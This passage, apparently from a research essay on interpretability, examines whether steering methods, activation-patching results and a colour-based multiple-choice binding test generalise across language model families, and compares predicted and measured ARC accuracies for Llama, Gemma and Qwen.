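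Results can differ between model families even at the same size. Da Silva and colleagues tested three steering methods, which change a model's behaviour by acting on its internal states or on predictions derived from them. One method, DoLa, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On one measure of accuracy on TruthfulQA, DoLa raised Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, left Olmo 7B at 25% and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

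The other two methods are forms of activation patching. The researcher compresses a set of worked examples into a vector, then inserts it into a prompt that has no examples, hoping the model will still do the task. Results varied widely across up to 36 models from 14 families, and many models didn't improve.

A failed steering method doesn't refute a mechanism found in another model, because steering has to improve the output and an explanation doesn't. But these methods relied on assumptions about where models process information that seemed sound when researchers had checked only a few models. The finding that a single layer and head are decisive in Olmo may likewise not hold in other models.

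ORION seems to point the other way, since patching moved the request between prompts in every model. Both studies patched states between prompts and searched over layers, but one difference is what the vector had to carry. ORION's prompts spell out the request, while the steering methods need the model to infer the task from examples. ORION also left out models that did badly on a task. Its general finding is only that the final token holds the request somewhere in the middle of the network. The layer varied from model to model, and in the one model that Variengien and Winsor examined closely, the heads varied from prompt to prompt. For multiple choice, too, the order of the steps is more likely to carry over to a new family than any layer number or list of heads.

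### A test of binding needn't contain knowledge

Wiegreffe and colleagues built the colour task to separate the ability to use the multiple-choice format from the knowledge that a particular dataset requires, not to represent an exam. Defenders can argue that adding recall and inference would make the task worse at this, because a model that could use the format might still fail for other reasons.

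The reply holds for several conclusions. Wrong letters on colour questions are still evidence of trouble with the format, whatever happens on harder questions. The finding about when Olmo learned the format during training also holds. Colour questions also require the last part of the path, from a chosen option to its letter, so a mechanism that works there is at least one that the model has.

This reply doesn't extend to claims about how or when models judge options. A study that finds the chosen option represented at the end of a list of colours has shown only where the model stores the result of a trivial comparison. The reply also doesn't guarantee that binding works equally well on other questions, and we would have to assume that it does to attribute all remaining errors to missing knowledge.

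That assumption can be checked against figures from Mueller and colleagues, who also measured accuracy with random letters in place of A to D. If the new letters disturb only the binding, they should reduce accuracy by the same factor on every dataset. Gemma falls from 100% to 70% on colours, so it should keep 70% of its score on science questions as well. The predictions below come from this calculation:

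| Model | ARC-Easy, predicted | ARC-Easy, measured | ARC-Challenge, predicted | ARC-Challenge, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 91% | 86% | 77% | 69% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 55% | 57% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 38% | 26% | 30% | 18% |

For Gemma, the colour questions predict the loss on science questions to within two points. For Llama, they underestimate it slightly. For Qwen, they're off by 12 points on both sets. The colour test has only 50 questions, so the predictions are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an error that large. Qwen seems to mishandle unusual letters more often when the options are longer or when it's less confident about which one is right. In a model like that, even the step from option to letter depends on the question, and a perfect score on colours with ordinary letters doesn't reveal this.
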